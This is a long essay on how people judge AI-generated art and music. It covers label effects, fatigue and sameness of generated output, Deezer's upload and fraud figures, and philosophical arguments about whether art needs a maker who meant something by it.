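Skill, creativity and intent concern how a work was made, so an accurate label is relevant to judging them. De Rooij found the largest effect for judgments of this kind. Similarly, *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* found that an AI label lowered the sensitivity people attributed to the artist (d = 0.68) about twice as much as the emotion they reported feeling (d = 0.35). People in Horton's experiment also reasonably guessed that an AI-labelled painting had taken less time to make. But the label would be no reason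 to rate the painting's colours lower, because it doesn't change how they look.

Liking and beauty are harder cases. Part of the pleasure of a painting may come from following someone's decisions, so a viewer who believes that nobody made any could reasonably enjoy it less. Wang's short texts count somewhat against this defence, because most of the penalty disappeared even though the texts gave no information about effort or intention. Viewers who had marked the paintings down because nobody had worked on them would have had no reason to stop, unless they took a thoughtful description as a sign of intention.

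Other results look more like prejudice. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 1,708 people found the same works less creative and less awe-inspiring when they were labelled as AI-made. In one experiment, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, the effect came entirely from people who believed that only humans can be creative. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, Horton's team reports that some penalty remained even when the AI had only assisted a human artist. A smaller human contribution may deserve a little less credit, but a person had still decided what the picture should be.

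Authorship labels affect AI models' judgments more than people's. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) had 556 people and 13 AI models judge passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions written by GPT-4, with true labels, false labels or none. The labels shifted people's judgments in favour of supposedly human writing by 14 percentage points, and the models' judgments by 34. Haverals suggests that the models learned this bias from human culture during training. A strong preference for work labelled as human can evidently be learned without repeated disappointment with machine-made art.

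People who have seen many careless generated pictures may reasonably skip the next one. But once they have studied a picture, low expectations are a weaker excuse for dismissing it, especially if people can't tell it from human work.

Some people object to AI art on moral grounds. One listener in *Perception of AI-Generated Music* wrote that it "undermines and abuses artists", and others mentioned training on music without the artists' consent. These objections are reasons not to buy or stream a song, however good it sounds. The results in *Moral echoes* suggest that moral disapproval can also make people find a song less beautiful, whether the maker is a person or a machine. Low ratings for AI-labelled music may therefore partly reflect moral objections to AI.

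Researchers could test how much of the penalty depends on effort. Bianchi and colleagues list this as an open question, and Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Mehler and colleagues in which people valued generated work more when they perceived human effort behind it. Viewers could be told that a picture took someone either ten minutes or 80 hours, and that the person used either an AI model or a brush. If their ratings depended on the hours and not the tool, they would be responding to effort. If the AI label lowered ratings of the 80-hour picture as much as ratings of the ten-minute one, lack of effort could not explain the penalty, and critics who defend it would have to say what else the person with the brush had put into the picture.

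## Does generated work hold an audience over time?

In nearly all the experiments so far, people saw or heard each work once, in a single sitting. A critic could accept every result and still argue that people tire of generated work over time, since someone might enjoy one generated song but not a month of them. People often call this material "slop", meaning both that it is careless and that there is far too much of it. Someone who thinks the typical generated picture is well made can still be sick of seeing forty a day.

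### Tricks that work the first time

In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers a theory of taste that would explain this. He starts with a post about fiction, *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, in which the blogger nostalgebraist criticised stories by the language model R1 for relying on "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that seize the reader's attention. Many join something abstract to something concrete. In one AI-written story, for example, a jar of someone's laughter breaks and the sound pools on the floor like amber. Alexander thinks some of these phrases make sense, but that they grate when they turn up every few sentences.

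He suspects that the cause was training in which people with little literary experience rated the model's writing. A small model trained on their ratings would learn a few tricks that are easy to produce and impressive at first sight. If each rater judged one story at a time, they would also miss overuse, because an overused phrase still seems fresh to someone reading it for the first time.

Alexander finds the same pattern in human work. He quotes a Kenyan writer whose school examiners rewarded essays that opened with a proverb and had people "strode purposefully" instead of walked. Pictures for small children are full of rainbows, sparkles and smiling animals. In his view, bad taste means overusing easy tricks that everyone naturally likes, to the point that people who know the form well find them irritating. An artist with good taste avoids these tricks so that the audience can notice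 subtler patterns.

The theory probably also applies to pictures and songs, which have their own easy devices, such as golden evening light or a key change before the last chorus. According to Alexander, whether a device is tiresome depends on what the audience has already seen. A pink and gold sunset may delight someone who has seen few generated pictures and annoy an illustrator who has seen thousands, and neither is wrong about the picture. Heavy viewers should therefore tire first, and a new model that relies on different devices should seem fresh for a while. Human painters can overuse sunsets too, but a popular model produces more of them in a day than a painter could in a lifetime.

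Alexander doesn't think experts' boredom should settle what counts as good. His young daughter gets more joy from a song called "Choo Choo Train" than he remembers ever getting from anything. He also imagines a superintelligence that finds all human art tacky and admires only spheres whose texture varies too finely for people to notice. If people needn't give up their greatest artists on its advice, he asks, why should ordinary people give up buildings with dragons on the roof because an expert is tired of them? This is a good defence of the newcomer's pleasure, but it doesn't show that the pleasure will last, since the expert was once a newcomer too.

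### Ghibli portraits and ultramarine

In late March 2025, OpenAI released an image model that could redraw photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Within days the pictures were all over the internet. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, made a picture of his children reading together and exclaimed in delight. He writes in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse* that by the third picture it was "less fun" and he began to feel sad.

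Hoel compares the experience to semantic satiation, in which a word loses its meaning when repeated many times in a row. The brain may respond less strongly to each repetition, and attention shifts from the word's meaning to its sound. Hoel counts even imperfect imitation as repetition, so many pictures that look roughly like Studio Ghibli's would make the style lose its meaning too. His children choose the studio's film *My Neighbor Totoro* every weekend, and he expected to feel more distant from it the next time, because it would "just be more Ghibli".

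This is a different complaint from the usual one about hollowness, since Hoel fears that generated pictures will make human work feel empty.

Alexander replied within days, in *The Colors of Her Coat* on Astral Codex Ten, that technology has made art less special many times before. Medieval painters made ultramarine, their best blue, from a stone mined in the mountains of Afghanistan, and saved it for the Virgin Mary's robe. After chemists learned to make it artificially, the artist Yves Klein could cover whole canvases in blue, and Alexander admits he would frown and walk past one. Hearing the tenor Enrico Caruso once meant a long journey to an opera house, but by 1910 people could hear him at home twenty times a day.

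Alexander thinks abundance has made him lose something deep, the ability to marvel at a live Caruso performance, though he can't wish that nobody had invented the phonograph. He advises paying better attention. He borrows the writer G. K. Chesterton's idea that the thousandth sunset can be as beautiful as the first, and he calls being unable to enjoy *Totoro* after too many imitations a "skill issue". He accepts that this doesn't solve the problem for society as a whole, because some people won't have the skill.

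The two writers agree that people enjoy things less when they are plentiful, and disagree mainly about whether people can do anything about it. Alexander's examples only partly fit AI-generated work. Records gave people more of Caruso's own singing, whereas the image model produced pictures that nobody at Studio Ghibli had drawn. His example of photography is closer, because a photographer could take a hundred pictures of Paris in a day and leave painters with less reason to paint it.

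Hoel has less evidence than his prose suggests. He got tired of three pictures he had made, and his remark about *Totoro* was a prediction about the coming weekend. Semantic satiation also wears off soon after the repetition stops. His children have watched *Totoro* so often that they act out the scenes by heart, and they still jump up and down on the couch. Repetition evidently doesn't make every work lose its meaning, at least for children. People may tire of many near-copies sooner than of one film they love.

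### How alike are the outputs?

People who complain about overuse assume that generators repeat themselves. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested this by connecting two models in a loop. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described the picture in up to 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. The loop ran 100 times with no person involved.

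The researchers started from 100 prompts chosen to be as different as possible. They ran each prompt with seven levels of randomness in the descriptions, for 700 runs in total. One run began with a prime minister studying papers about a fragile peace deal. Its pictures changed to people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room.

Software sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, among them stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palace interiors and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music". More randomness made the pictures change more between steps, but they still ended in the same kinds of scene. Pairings of other image and description models also ended in groups of similar pictures.

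The count of 12 is only rough. When the team sorted the runs at each setting separately, the same method mostly found between 15 and 20 groups, and combining the runs can't reduce the number of distinct motifs. Some groups are also very broad, such as the one that contains both landscapes and animals. Still, the same bridges, lonely trees and rooms with three tall windows clearly recur among the final pictures.

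The set-up may have encouraged stock scenes. The researchers told LLaVA to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms", which suit a lighthouse in a storm better than a man reading a memo, and the 50-word limit removed detail at every step. People also drift in similar conditions. Hintze and colleagues cite the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and images along a chain from memory and found that the content gradually came to fit their expectations. Without human chains that start from the same pictures and use the same word limit, it is hard to know whether the machines drift further than people do. Most people also don't use generators this way. They write a new prompt for each picture, and a new prompt can produce a different kind of scene.

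*MADlibs* (Keating, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use, because each prompt produced one piece of music. It tested three open models, including ACE-Step, with 10,000 prompts from each of five methods, producing about 150,000 pieces. One method left the prompt blank. Another combined a mood, a style and an instrument, as in "tense lo-fi hip hop featuring acoustic guitar". The other three filled in gaps, as in the party game Mad Libs, in sentence patterns taken from real descriptions of music. Software measured the key, tempo, instruments and changes in volume, and compared them with those of 10,000 human recordings from Jamendo.

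The generated music covered a narrower range than the human music. Depending on the model, it repeated certain tempos, left out silences, or used standard band line-ups too often. Changing the model affected the music more than changing the prompting method. Keating and colleagues point out that users would rarely notice these patterns, because they hear one result at a time. A collection can therefore seem monotonous even when each song seems fine on its own.

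Some of the narrowness may come from the prompts. The method that combined moods, styles and instruments could produce only 64 prompts, and a musician with a definite idea might get more varied music from a model than random words can. The team also didn't test Suno or Udio.

Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Bias beyond Borders*, did test both, along with Mureka and Riffusion. They generated about 73,000 songs from descriptions of some 9,300 artists in 79 countries, and used software to measure how closely the songs resembled real recordings. The match was best for North America and much worse for sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia. In five of the six regional genres with the poorest match, Mureka's songs were closer to real pop and rock than to real examples of the intended genre. Suno's opera and its ghazals, a kind of sung poetry, were also closer to pop.

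These six genres were the worst cases, so the drift is probably weaker in other genres. One of the team's sample prompts, for a Turkish band, lists "pop/rock" beside Turkish folk and Sufi music, so the generators may sometimes have been following instructions. But when a model turns ghazals into pop, someone who asks it for music from all over the world will hear less variety than they asked for.

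### Do people get tired of it?

Software can measure sameness, but not whether it bores listeners. Research on music in general gives some reason to expect that it does. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes experiments by Gold and colleagues in which people found very predictable music monotonous and completely random melodies chaotic, and preferred something in between. They also liked fragments less when they heard them again. Other research has found that people often like a tune better after hearing it a few times. These findings can both be true if liking rises over the first few hearings and then falls. If generated songs are more predictable than human ones, people may tire of them sooner, though Gold's experiments did not compare the two.

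People who see a lot of generated pictures report fatigue. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed a group of Chinese painters over time. Some were excited at first, but by 2025 they spoke of boredom and unease. One said AI works were everywhere and all a bit too perfect, and that "after a while it's numbing". This is what Alexander's theory predicts for heavy viewers. But the painters often knew the pictures were generated, and had reason to worry about their own work. People may also go numb from scrolling past hundreds of human-made fantasy pictures every day.

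Surveys show interest in AI music falling. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that interest declined from May to November in a survey by the data company Luminate, as some people's views changed from positive to negative. About a third were indifferent. In a November 2026 survey of eight countries for Deezer, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully generated song at least once out of curiosity, down from 66% a year earlier. These answers concern the idea of AI music, which people may have come to dislike because of news about fraud or artists' incomes, without having heard many generated songs or tired of the ones they heard.

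A better test would follow the same people for weeks. The closest example is a month-long chatbot experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). People at first found an AI that sought a relationship with them more engaging than one that avoided it, by 11 percentage points, but its appeal declined with continued use. Researchers could test music similarly by giving people an unlabelled playlist of either generated or human songs for a month. The human songs would have to come from many artists of ordinary talent, because people can also tire of a single band in a month.

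### Half the uploads and a sliver of the listening

Deezer publishes figures on how much generated music it receives and how much of it people play.

| | Generated tracks per day | Share of uploads | Share of plays | Fraudulent share of those plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% | Up to 85% (in 2025) |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | Up to 85% (in 2025) |

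The November figures come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, and the January figures come from its *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. The latest figures come from the company's own announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

Fraudulent plays mostly come from bots. Someone uploads thousands of tracks and has software play them repeatedly to collect royalties, which Deezer withholds when it detects the fraud. Up to 85% of plays of generated tracks were fraudulent, compared with about 8% of plays across Deezer's whole catalogue.

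The audience for generated tracks on Deezer looks much smaller once fraudulent plays are excluded. Generated tracks receive between 10 and 30 of every 1,000 plays. If 85% of those are fraudulent, between 1.5 and 4.5 come from real listeners. Real listeners account for about 920 of every 1,000 plays overall, so between one in 600 and one in 200 of their plays is of a generated track. This is a rough estimate, because 85% is an upper limit and describes 2025. The November 2025 figures give about 1.5 genuine plays per 1,000, so real listening to generated tracks may have tripled since then or not grown at all.

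The upload figure counts only new tracks, while the figure for plays covers the whole catalogue, including decades of hits. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that people have heard generated music and rejected it. Most new songs by unknown people also find few listeners. Suppose that all new songs by unknown artists together received 1% of genuine plays, and that half of those songs were generated. The generated songs would then match the human ones with 0.5% of genuine plays, which is close to the top of the estimate. A proper comparison would need the number of plays for human songs that are equally new and obscure.

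Many of the uploaders weren't trying to please listeners. Deezer believes that fraud is the main reason people upload fully generated tracks, and a track made for bots doesn't have to be good. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete generated tracks linked to fraud, along with any that nobody had played for at least six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. The failure of these tracks is therefore weak evidence about whether generated songs that somebody cared about can hold an audience.

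Deezer also keeps the audience for generated music small. It labels fully generated tracks and leaves them out of its automatic recommendations and its own playlists. By August 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million tracks. Listeners on Deezer mostly come across a generated song only if they search for it, follow a link or find it in someone else's playlist.

More than 53,000 people moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully generated track in their playlists. In Deezer's survey, 74% of people who use streaming services didn't think they had any. If the same share of those surveyed had one, at least 31% would have had a generated track without realising it.

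The 57% includes anyone who saved even one generated song, so it is compatible with generated music's tiny share of plays. If each saved song had only a 0.3% chance of being generated, someone with 300 saved songs would have a 59% chance of having at least one. Still, saving a song is better evidence of liking it than playing it once, and many of these people apparently saved one without suspecting it was generated.

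### A million listeners, 3,000 buyers

A generated act can gain a large audience quickly when a streaming service doesn't limit its reach. The Velvet Sundown, a folk-rock band, appeared in June 2025 with an online biography that presented its members as real people. Within weeks it had passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify. After journalists and listeners questioned whether the band existed, the biography changed to describe a synthetic project under human creative direction.

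Spotify's "monthly listeners" are the people who have played an artist at least once in the past 28 days. Someone who heard one song on a playlist and never came back counts as much as someone who played the artist's albums every day. The Velvet Sundown reached many people through playlists, and others listened because they were curious about its mysterious origin. A million monthly listeners therefore doesn't show that people kept listening.

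Buying a song takes more commitment than letting a playlist run, but sales charts don't measure whether buyers keep listening. Few people still buy downloads, so a small group of enthusiasts, or of people who find the idea of an AI-generated hit funny, can put a song at the top. "Walk My Walk" needed only about 3,000 paid downloads to top its Billboard chart.

Xania Monet, a singer who exists only as a generated voice and image, also topped Billboard's R&B download chart in 2025. A human poet, Telisha Jones, writes the words and uses Suno to turn them into songs. One of them, "How Was I Supposed to Know?", then entered Billboard's chart of songs played on adult R&B radio stations. Stations usually drop songs that make listeners switch off, so this is somewhat better evidence of lasting appeal than a week of download sales. However, the story of a generated singer may have helped to get the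 song on air.

Charts may become less informative about generated music. In the survey for Deezer, 60% of streaming users said that fully generated songs should not appear on the major charts alongside human-made ones. If chart companies exclude these songs, a generated song could have a large and loyal audience and still not appear on the major charts.

Fame also gives human music an advantage that has little to do with how a song sounds. Millions of people already want to hear a well-known singer's new single, and tours and interviews attract more listeners. Most generated acts have no past records, no concerts and no one to interview. A talented human who recorded at home and never performed would have much the same problem. Some critics would answer that following a person's career is part of what people value in music. That would explain a small audience for generated songs even if the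 songs had no faults.

Streaming companies hold the data that would best show whether generated songs keep their listeners. They could count how many people who came across an unlabelled generated song on a playlist skipped it, how many saved it, and how many played it again a month later. They could then compare those figures with the same figures for human songs of the same genre and age by equally unknown artists. Deezer's recent records would be of limited use because it labels generated songs and doesn't recommend them, so the data would have to come from a service that treats both kinds alike.

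## Does a work need a maker who meant something by it?

Streaming data may one day show that people keep playing certain generated songs for years. Critics such as Johnstone would still object, because they want music to come from a person. Long before computers, philosophers were asking whether the origin of a beautiful thing matters.

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant describes a host whose guests have come to enjoy the country air. He has no nightingale, so he hides a boy in a thicket with a reed in his mouth. The boy imitates the song perfectly and the guests are delighted. But Kant says that once people discover a fraud like this, nobody can bear to listen for long.

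The guests in Kant's story want to hear a bird, and the song disappoints them because a human made it. So although the story seems to support critics of AI, it doesn't show that beauty needs a human maker. Kant thought people took a special interest in natural beauty because nature made it, and he linked that interest to moral feeling. In the same passage, someone who loves wild flowers loses this interest when he learns that the flowers are artificial, though he might still use them to decorate his room and impress visitors.

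The guests may also have resented being fooled. If the host had introduced the boy as a gifted mimic, they might have applauded. The philosopher Arthur Danto (1974) points out in *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* that people can enjoy how well a man imitates a crow only if they know he is imitating one. Kant also expected the pleasure to vanish, but in experiments an AI label usually lowers ratings only modestly.

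A maker could matter in at least three ways. Learning that nobody made a work could spoil the experience of looking or listening, as in Kant's story. The lack of a maker could change the work's status, so that it no longer counts as art, or counts as a different work from one that looks or sounds identical. Or it could change the relation between audience and artist, as when a fan learns that a singer doesn't exist. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

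### Identical pictures with different meanings

In *The Artworld*, Danto (1964) imagines two painters who each decorate a wall of a science library. Their murals turn out identical, each with a black horizontal line across a white background. In *Newton's First Law*, the line is the path of a particle that no force disturbs, and it runs from edge to edge to suggest that the path continues beyond the mural. In *Newton's Third Law*, the line is where two masses press against each other. The white area is therefore one continuous space in the first mural and two solid blocks in the second.

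Nobody could tell these murals apart in a blind test, but a viewer who sees two blocks in the first one would misunderstand it. So even if viewers can't tell a generated picture from a painting, the two may mean different things, or one may mean nothing.

Danto took the problem from the art of his time, such as the boxes Andy Warhol exhibited in 1964, which looked much like the cartons in which Brillo shipped its soap pads. *The Institutional Theory of Art* quotes Danto's conclusion that seeing something as art requires "something the eye cannot descry", namely some knowledge of art's history and theories. In *Ontology, Criticism, and the Riddle of Art Versus Non-Art*, Danto (2008) gives two conditions for a work of art: it has a meaning, and it embodies that meaning. Warhol's boxes celebrate James Harvey's original carton, which celebrates Brillo.

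Danto's closest example to machine output is a centrifuge full of paint and varnish. Someone spins it, and by freak chance the paint lands on a canvas and looks exactly like Rembrandt's *The Polish Rider*. Danto thinks the splatter is neither deep nor searching, because it has the wrong kind of history to mean anything.

That seems right about the splatter, but a generated picture isn't an accident. Someone who asks for a solitary rider gets one because painters painted riders, other people captioned the paintings, and this person wanted a rider. Danto's argument shows that a picture's history matters to its status as art, but not whether this history is enough. Giving the picture a title may help. Suppose two people exhibit the same generated picture of an empty chair, one as *Dad* and the other as *Autumn Furniture Sale*. By Danto's reasoning, they could have made two different works from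 identical output.

Danto also points out that a critic who calls a blank canvas in a gallery empty is judging a work of art. An unused canvas isn't empty in that sense, because nobody has offered it as something with content. Anyone who says that generated pictures are hollow and also aren't art therefore has to explain how something that could never have had a meaning can disappoint by lacking one. They could reply that a generated picture disappoints because it looks as if it means something and doesn't.

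### Art as an achievement

The philosopher Denis Dutton, in *Artistic Crimes*, imagines two friends listening to a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études*. One is dazzled by the pianist's speed, but loses his enthusiasm when the other tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the recording. Dutton thinks this reaction is legitimate, because the listener was admiring what he thought a person had done with ten fingers. Some theorists would call the listener a snob or say he is confused, since the sound has not changed.

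Dutton argues that every work of art is partly a performance in which someone solves a problem. Fifteenth-century Italian painters, for example, had to give the Virgin Mary a red robe and a blue cloak, two colours that are hard to harmonise. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, while Filippino Lippi used it to cover the robe completely. A viewer who doesn't know the rule may find the colours pleasant but will miss what the painter achieved.

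On this theory, a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement. In the 1930s the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren passed off his own painting as a Vermeer, and a leading expert called it Vermeer's masterpiece. Van Meegeren was skilled, but at imitating a style nearly three centuries old. The Velvet Sundown's first biography misled listeners in a similar way.

Dutton does not object to new technology, though, as long as listeners know what they are praising. He thinks they may one day praise a record company for its "marvellous tempo-engineering". His argument therefore counts against generated work that people pass off as human, but not against generated work that is honestly labelled.

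Labelling a work honestly doesn't settle how much there is to admire in it. Dutton reports the philosopher Kendall Walton's remark that if an all-powerful God made the Grand Canyon, it was hardly an achievement, because it was "too easy to be impressive". Getting a finished song from one sentence is hardly an achievement for the same reason. The engineers who built the model achieved a great deal, but admiring them for the song would be a bit like admiring a piano maker for a sonata.

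Dutton presents this as an argument about what art is, and so about a work's status. It is more convincing about how audiences relate to artists, since admiration requires someone to admire. It is least convincing about how people experience a work, where he doubts that anyone, except perhaps an infant, ever responds only to the surface. But people hum tunes from adverts without wondering what problem the composer solved, and Dutton himself distinguishes enjoying something from admiring it.

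*Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding* argues that philosophers have underestimated the harm of undetected forgery by concentrating on the forged work itself. Van Meegeren's career shows how the harm could spread. In Dutton's account, his first fake was a plausible Vermeer. Later ones looked more and more like van Meegeren's own work, but experts accepted them because they matched the earlier fakes. A student who learns about Monet from image searches full of generated Monets could similarly get a false idea of his style, and so understand his work less well, even if they enjoyed every picture.

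### The category in which people see a work

In *Categories of Art* (1970), Walton imagines a society without paintings. Its artists make "guernicas", which have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but surfaces that stick out in various ways. Walton imagines that people there would see Picasso's original as an unusually flat guernica and find it "cold, stark, lifeless" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression*, 2020). People used to paintings take the flatness for granted and find the picture violent and full of life.

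This could explain some label effects without assuming that viewers are prejudiced. A fine finish may impress viewers of an oil painting because many painters can't manage it. In a generated picture, where a fine finish is common, viewers may take it for granted and look for something else. The same picture could then seem accomplished to someone who thinks it is an oil painting and bland to someone who thinks it is generated.

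Walton thinks that some ways of seeing a work are correct and others are mistakes. Savčić (2025), in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects*, lists his four considerations for choosing the correct category:

- The work has many of the features that are standard in that category.
- The work is better, or more pleasing, when people see it in that category.
- The artist intended or expected people to see it that way.
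- The artist's society recognised the category.

Savčić applies these to AICAN, an image generator from Rutgers University intended as a nearly autonomous artist. Its training rewarded pictures that looked like art but penalised them for fitting a known style. AICAN's pictures therefore belong to no established style, and no artist intended a category for them. Savčić compares them to clouds, which one person can find vivid and another dull without either being mistaken, and concludes that they are aesthetic objects but not artworks.

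The argument is about status, and it works best for a system designed to avoid every known style. Someone who asks for an Impressionist riverside café and keeps the picture that looks most like one intends it to belong to a category that everyone recognises. That picture can satisfy all four considerations. Savčić limits the argument to AICAN pictures that no human artist has modified.

### How many choices does a prompt contain?

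In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that art results from making a lot of choices. A writer makes roughly 10,000 choices in a 10,000-word story, but only about 100 in a 100-word prompt, so the program has to fill in the rest. Chiang thinks it can do this by averaging other people's choices, which gives bland results, or by imitating a particular artist, which gives derivative ones.

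Supporters of AI art often compare it to photography, which also seemed to involve few choices at first. Chiang answers that photographers turned out to have a vast number of choices, whereas a prompt of a few hundred words can't hold nearly as many as a painter makes. He also rejects the idea that the large choices are the important ones. He notes that many novelists have been offered a great idea for a book in return for half the proceeds, by people who seem to think of writing the sentences as a chore.

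One reply is that people who use generators also make choices when they select and edit the output. Chiang accepts this in the case of the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 and exhibited 20.

Picking one picture from 5,000 gives a person less control than it may seem. It narrows the possibilities about as much as 12 yes-or-no decisions, because halving 5,000 twelve times leaves about one. To match 30 such decisions, a person would have to choose from about a billion pictures. But Miller also had DALL-E 2 revise its images again and again, so each decision could build on earlier ones. A thousand rounds with one yes-or-no decision each would add up to a thousand decisions. Revising in rounds is therefore a much better answer to Chiang than picking from a large batch.

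Counting choices is also a poor way to decide what is art. Danto credits Harvey, not Warhol, with *Brillo Box*'s memorable look, since Warhol didn't design it. Marcel Duchamp became famous for exhibiting a urinal he had not made. Savčić objects to comparing generated pictures with Duchamp's urinal, because the urinal's significance lies in its lack of beauty, while generated pictures get attention for their looks. The distinction is fair, but Duchamp still made very few choices.

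Chiang's argument therefore shows at most that someone who types a short prompt deserves little credit for the details. It doesn't rule out art made with AI, and he says a person who used tens of thousands of words to control an image closely could deserve to be called an artist. In 2024 he doubted that companies would build a tool for working this way, because they wanted to sell images that took little effort. Newer generators can start from a person's own sketch, so his doubts are already partly out of date.

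*AI can't make art, only you can* replies that what matters is the meaning a person gives a work through their choices, not how many choices they make. Chiang moves towards this view himself when he writes that an apology doesn't have to be original, because its value depends on whether the speaker is sincere. He also discusses a Google advertisement in which a father uses AI to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. The girl's own letter would probably have looked like many others, but it would have been heartfelt.

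This second argument is about the relation between two people, and it doesn't require them to write every word themselves. Chiang accepts that people send shop-bought greeting cards, because the recipient knows that somebody else wrote the verse. By the same reasoning, a man who generates a song for his wife's birthday, and tells her how he made it, can mean the words.

### The comfort of a shared experience

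Art can also show people that they are not alone. James Baldwin said Dostoevsky and Dickens taught him that the things that tormented him most were what connected him with everyone who had ever lived.

Suppose a woman felt relieved when her mother died and has never told anyone. She then hears a song about that kind of relief. If someone wrote it from life, she learns that at least one other person has felt the same, but she learns much less if a model produced the same words.

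A detail like the baby monitor used to be fairly good evidence that the writer had lived through the experience, because people who hadn't rarely thought of it. Artists also tend to disguise their most private feelings, so a listener who recognises one may feel that the artist is speaking to her in code. But a model trained on enough lyrics and confessions can produce both the detail and the code without any such experience. Once listeners know this, they may start to doubt human songs as well.

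The argument doesn't show that the generated song is badly written or that it isn't art. It also proves less about human work than it seems to, since a songwriter whose mother is alive could have made the story up too. Readers already accept that crime novelists write about things they haven't done. And many works don't offer this kind of comfort at all.

### Judging the work without its maker

In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that critics should not judge a poem by what its author intended. If the poem succeeds, readers can see that from the poem, and if it fails, explaining the author's plan will not change that. A defender of AI could argue that a generated poem should be judged the same way. But Wimsatt and Beardsley were writing about how to judge poems and did not claim that a poem needs no author. They accepted that a poem's words come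 out of somebody's head.

Savčić describes a later dispute about whether critics can manage without the artist's intention. Daniel Nathan argued that a sensitive critic could recognise Schoenberg's early twelve-tone music as a new kind of music from its features alone. Walton replied that any work fits countless categories, including absurd ones, and invented one for a Stravinsky song based partly on the ratio between its longest and shortest notes. He thought that excluding such categories required both the artist's intention and the categories that society recognises. For most generated songs, though, society's categories are probably enough, because listeners know how to hear a country ballad whatever its maker intended.

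Formalists go further and locate a work's beauty in its shapes, colours and sounds. Nick Zangwill, whose moderate version Savčić criticises, would say that Picasso's *Guernica* is just as lively in Walton's imaginary society as anywhere else. It is lively for a painting and lifeless for a guernica, as a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. Savčić finds this counterintuitive and asks for evidence that liveliness belongs to the picture alone.

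Even if Zangwill is right, his claim that identical works are equally beautiful covers only abstract works that don't depend on their context. He accepts that history can matter to a picture of something. Formalism is therefore a good defence of a generated abstract pattern or instrumental piece, but a weaker defence of a generated ballad about terrible suffering.

Formalists and Dutton may disagree less than they appear to. The philosopher B. V. E. Hyde would use the term "aesthetic value" only for a work's aesthetic properties and treat its full value as wider. A generated picture and an identical painting could then have the same aesthetic value, though the painting would also be an achievement.

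The simplest argument that defenders of generated work make is from natural beauty. Many people don't believe that anyone made the Grand Canyon, yet they don't call it hollow, so a beautiful experience doesn't need a maker who meant something by it.

But Kant's guests show that people can care about origins in nature too. Someone who climbed a hill for the sunset might feel cheated on learning that it was a projection. "Walk My Walk" also differs from a canyon because it has a narrator who says "I", which invites listeners to imagine a person. The comparison with nature works better for a generated landscape or an ambient track.

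### Meaning borrowed from other people

A generated work may also get meaning from human work. If a model puts an empty chair in a picture about grief, that is because people have used empty chairs to express grief. A walker who hears an echo of someone shouting "help" learns that someone is in trouble, even though Danto says that an echo of a remark isn't about anything.

Chiang would not give the user credit for meaning of this kind. He compares using a generator to handing in an essay that consists of a five-page quotation, and he doesn't think rewording the quotation would change much. If he is right, generated work can move people, as EMI's mazurka moved Hofstadter, because it inherits meaning from earlier work, but much of the credit belongs to the artists who made that earlier work.

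Inherited meaning may also be too general. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why There Are No AI Masterpieces* borrows the writer Adam Mastroianni's description of AI prose as "all necklace, no neck", where the neck is the particular life and time a work comes from. On this view, a model has everyone's context and so lacks a particular one of its own. The essay imagines that Picasso had abandoned *Guernica* in a forest and told nobody. Someone who found it 80 years later would want to know above all who had made it and why. According to the essay, these questions have no answer for generated pictures.

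The hiker would certainly ask, but she could see that *Guernica* was about suffering before anyone told her about the Spanish Civil War, because it contains a screaming horse and a woman holding a dead child. Generated pictures can have a context too. A commenter on the essay pointed out that serious AI artists choose or even shoot the training pictures, write and revise prompts, and then print, title and tell stories about the results. The Algorithmic Bridge itself predicts that someone will eventually make a masterpiece with AI.

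### Soul or signal

Marmorstein (2025), in *AI art doesn't lack 'soul', it lacks signal*, takes a position between the two sides. He starts from Leo Tolstoy's view that art passes on a feeling the artist has had. He thinks people call a work "soulless" when it is beautiful but passes on no such feeling. He considers many generated pictures soulless because the people who prompted them weren't trying to express anything. But someone who spends hours revising a picture until it matches a vision is making art, by both Tolstoy's standard and his own.

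Audiences often dismiss that person's work too, which Marmorstein attributes to its lack of signal. A beautiful painting used to be evidence that someone had spent days or weeks on it, after years of training. People rarely worked that hard unless they thought they had something worth expressing, so beauty was indirect evidence of inspiration. Generators can now produce beautiful work with little human effort, so viewers can no longer infer much about effort or inspiration from beauty.

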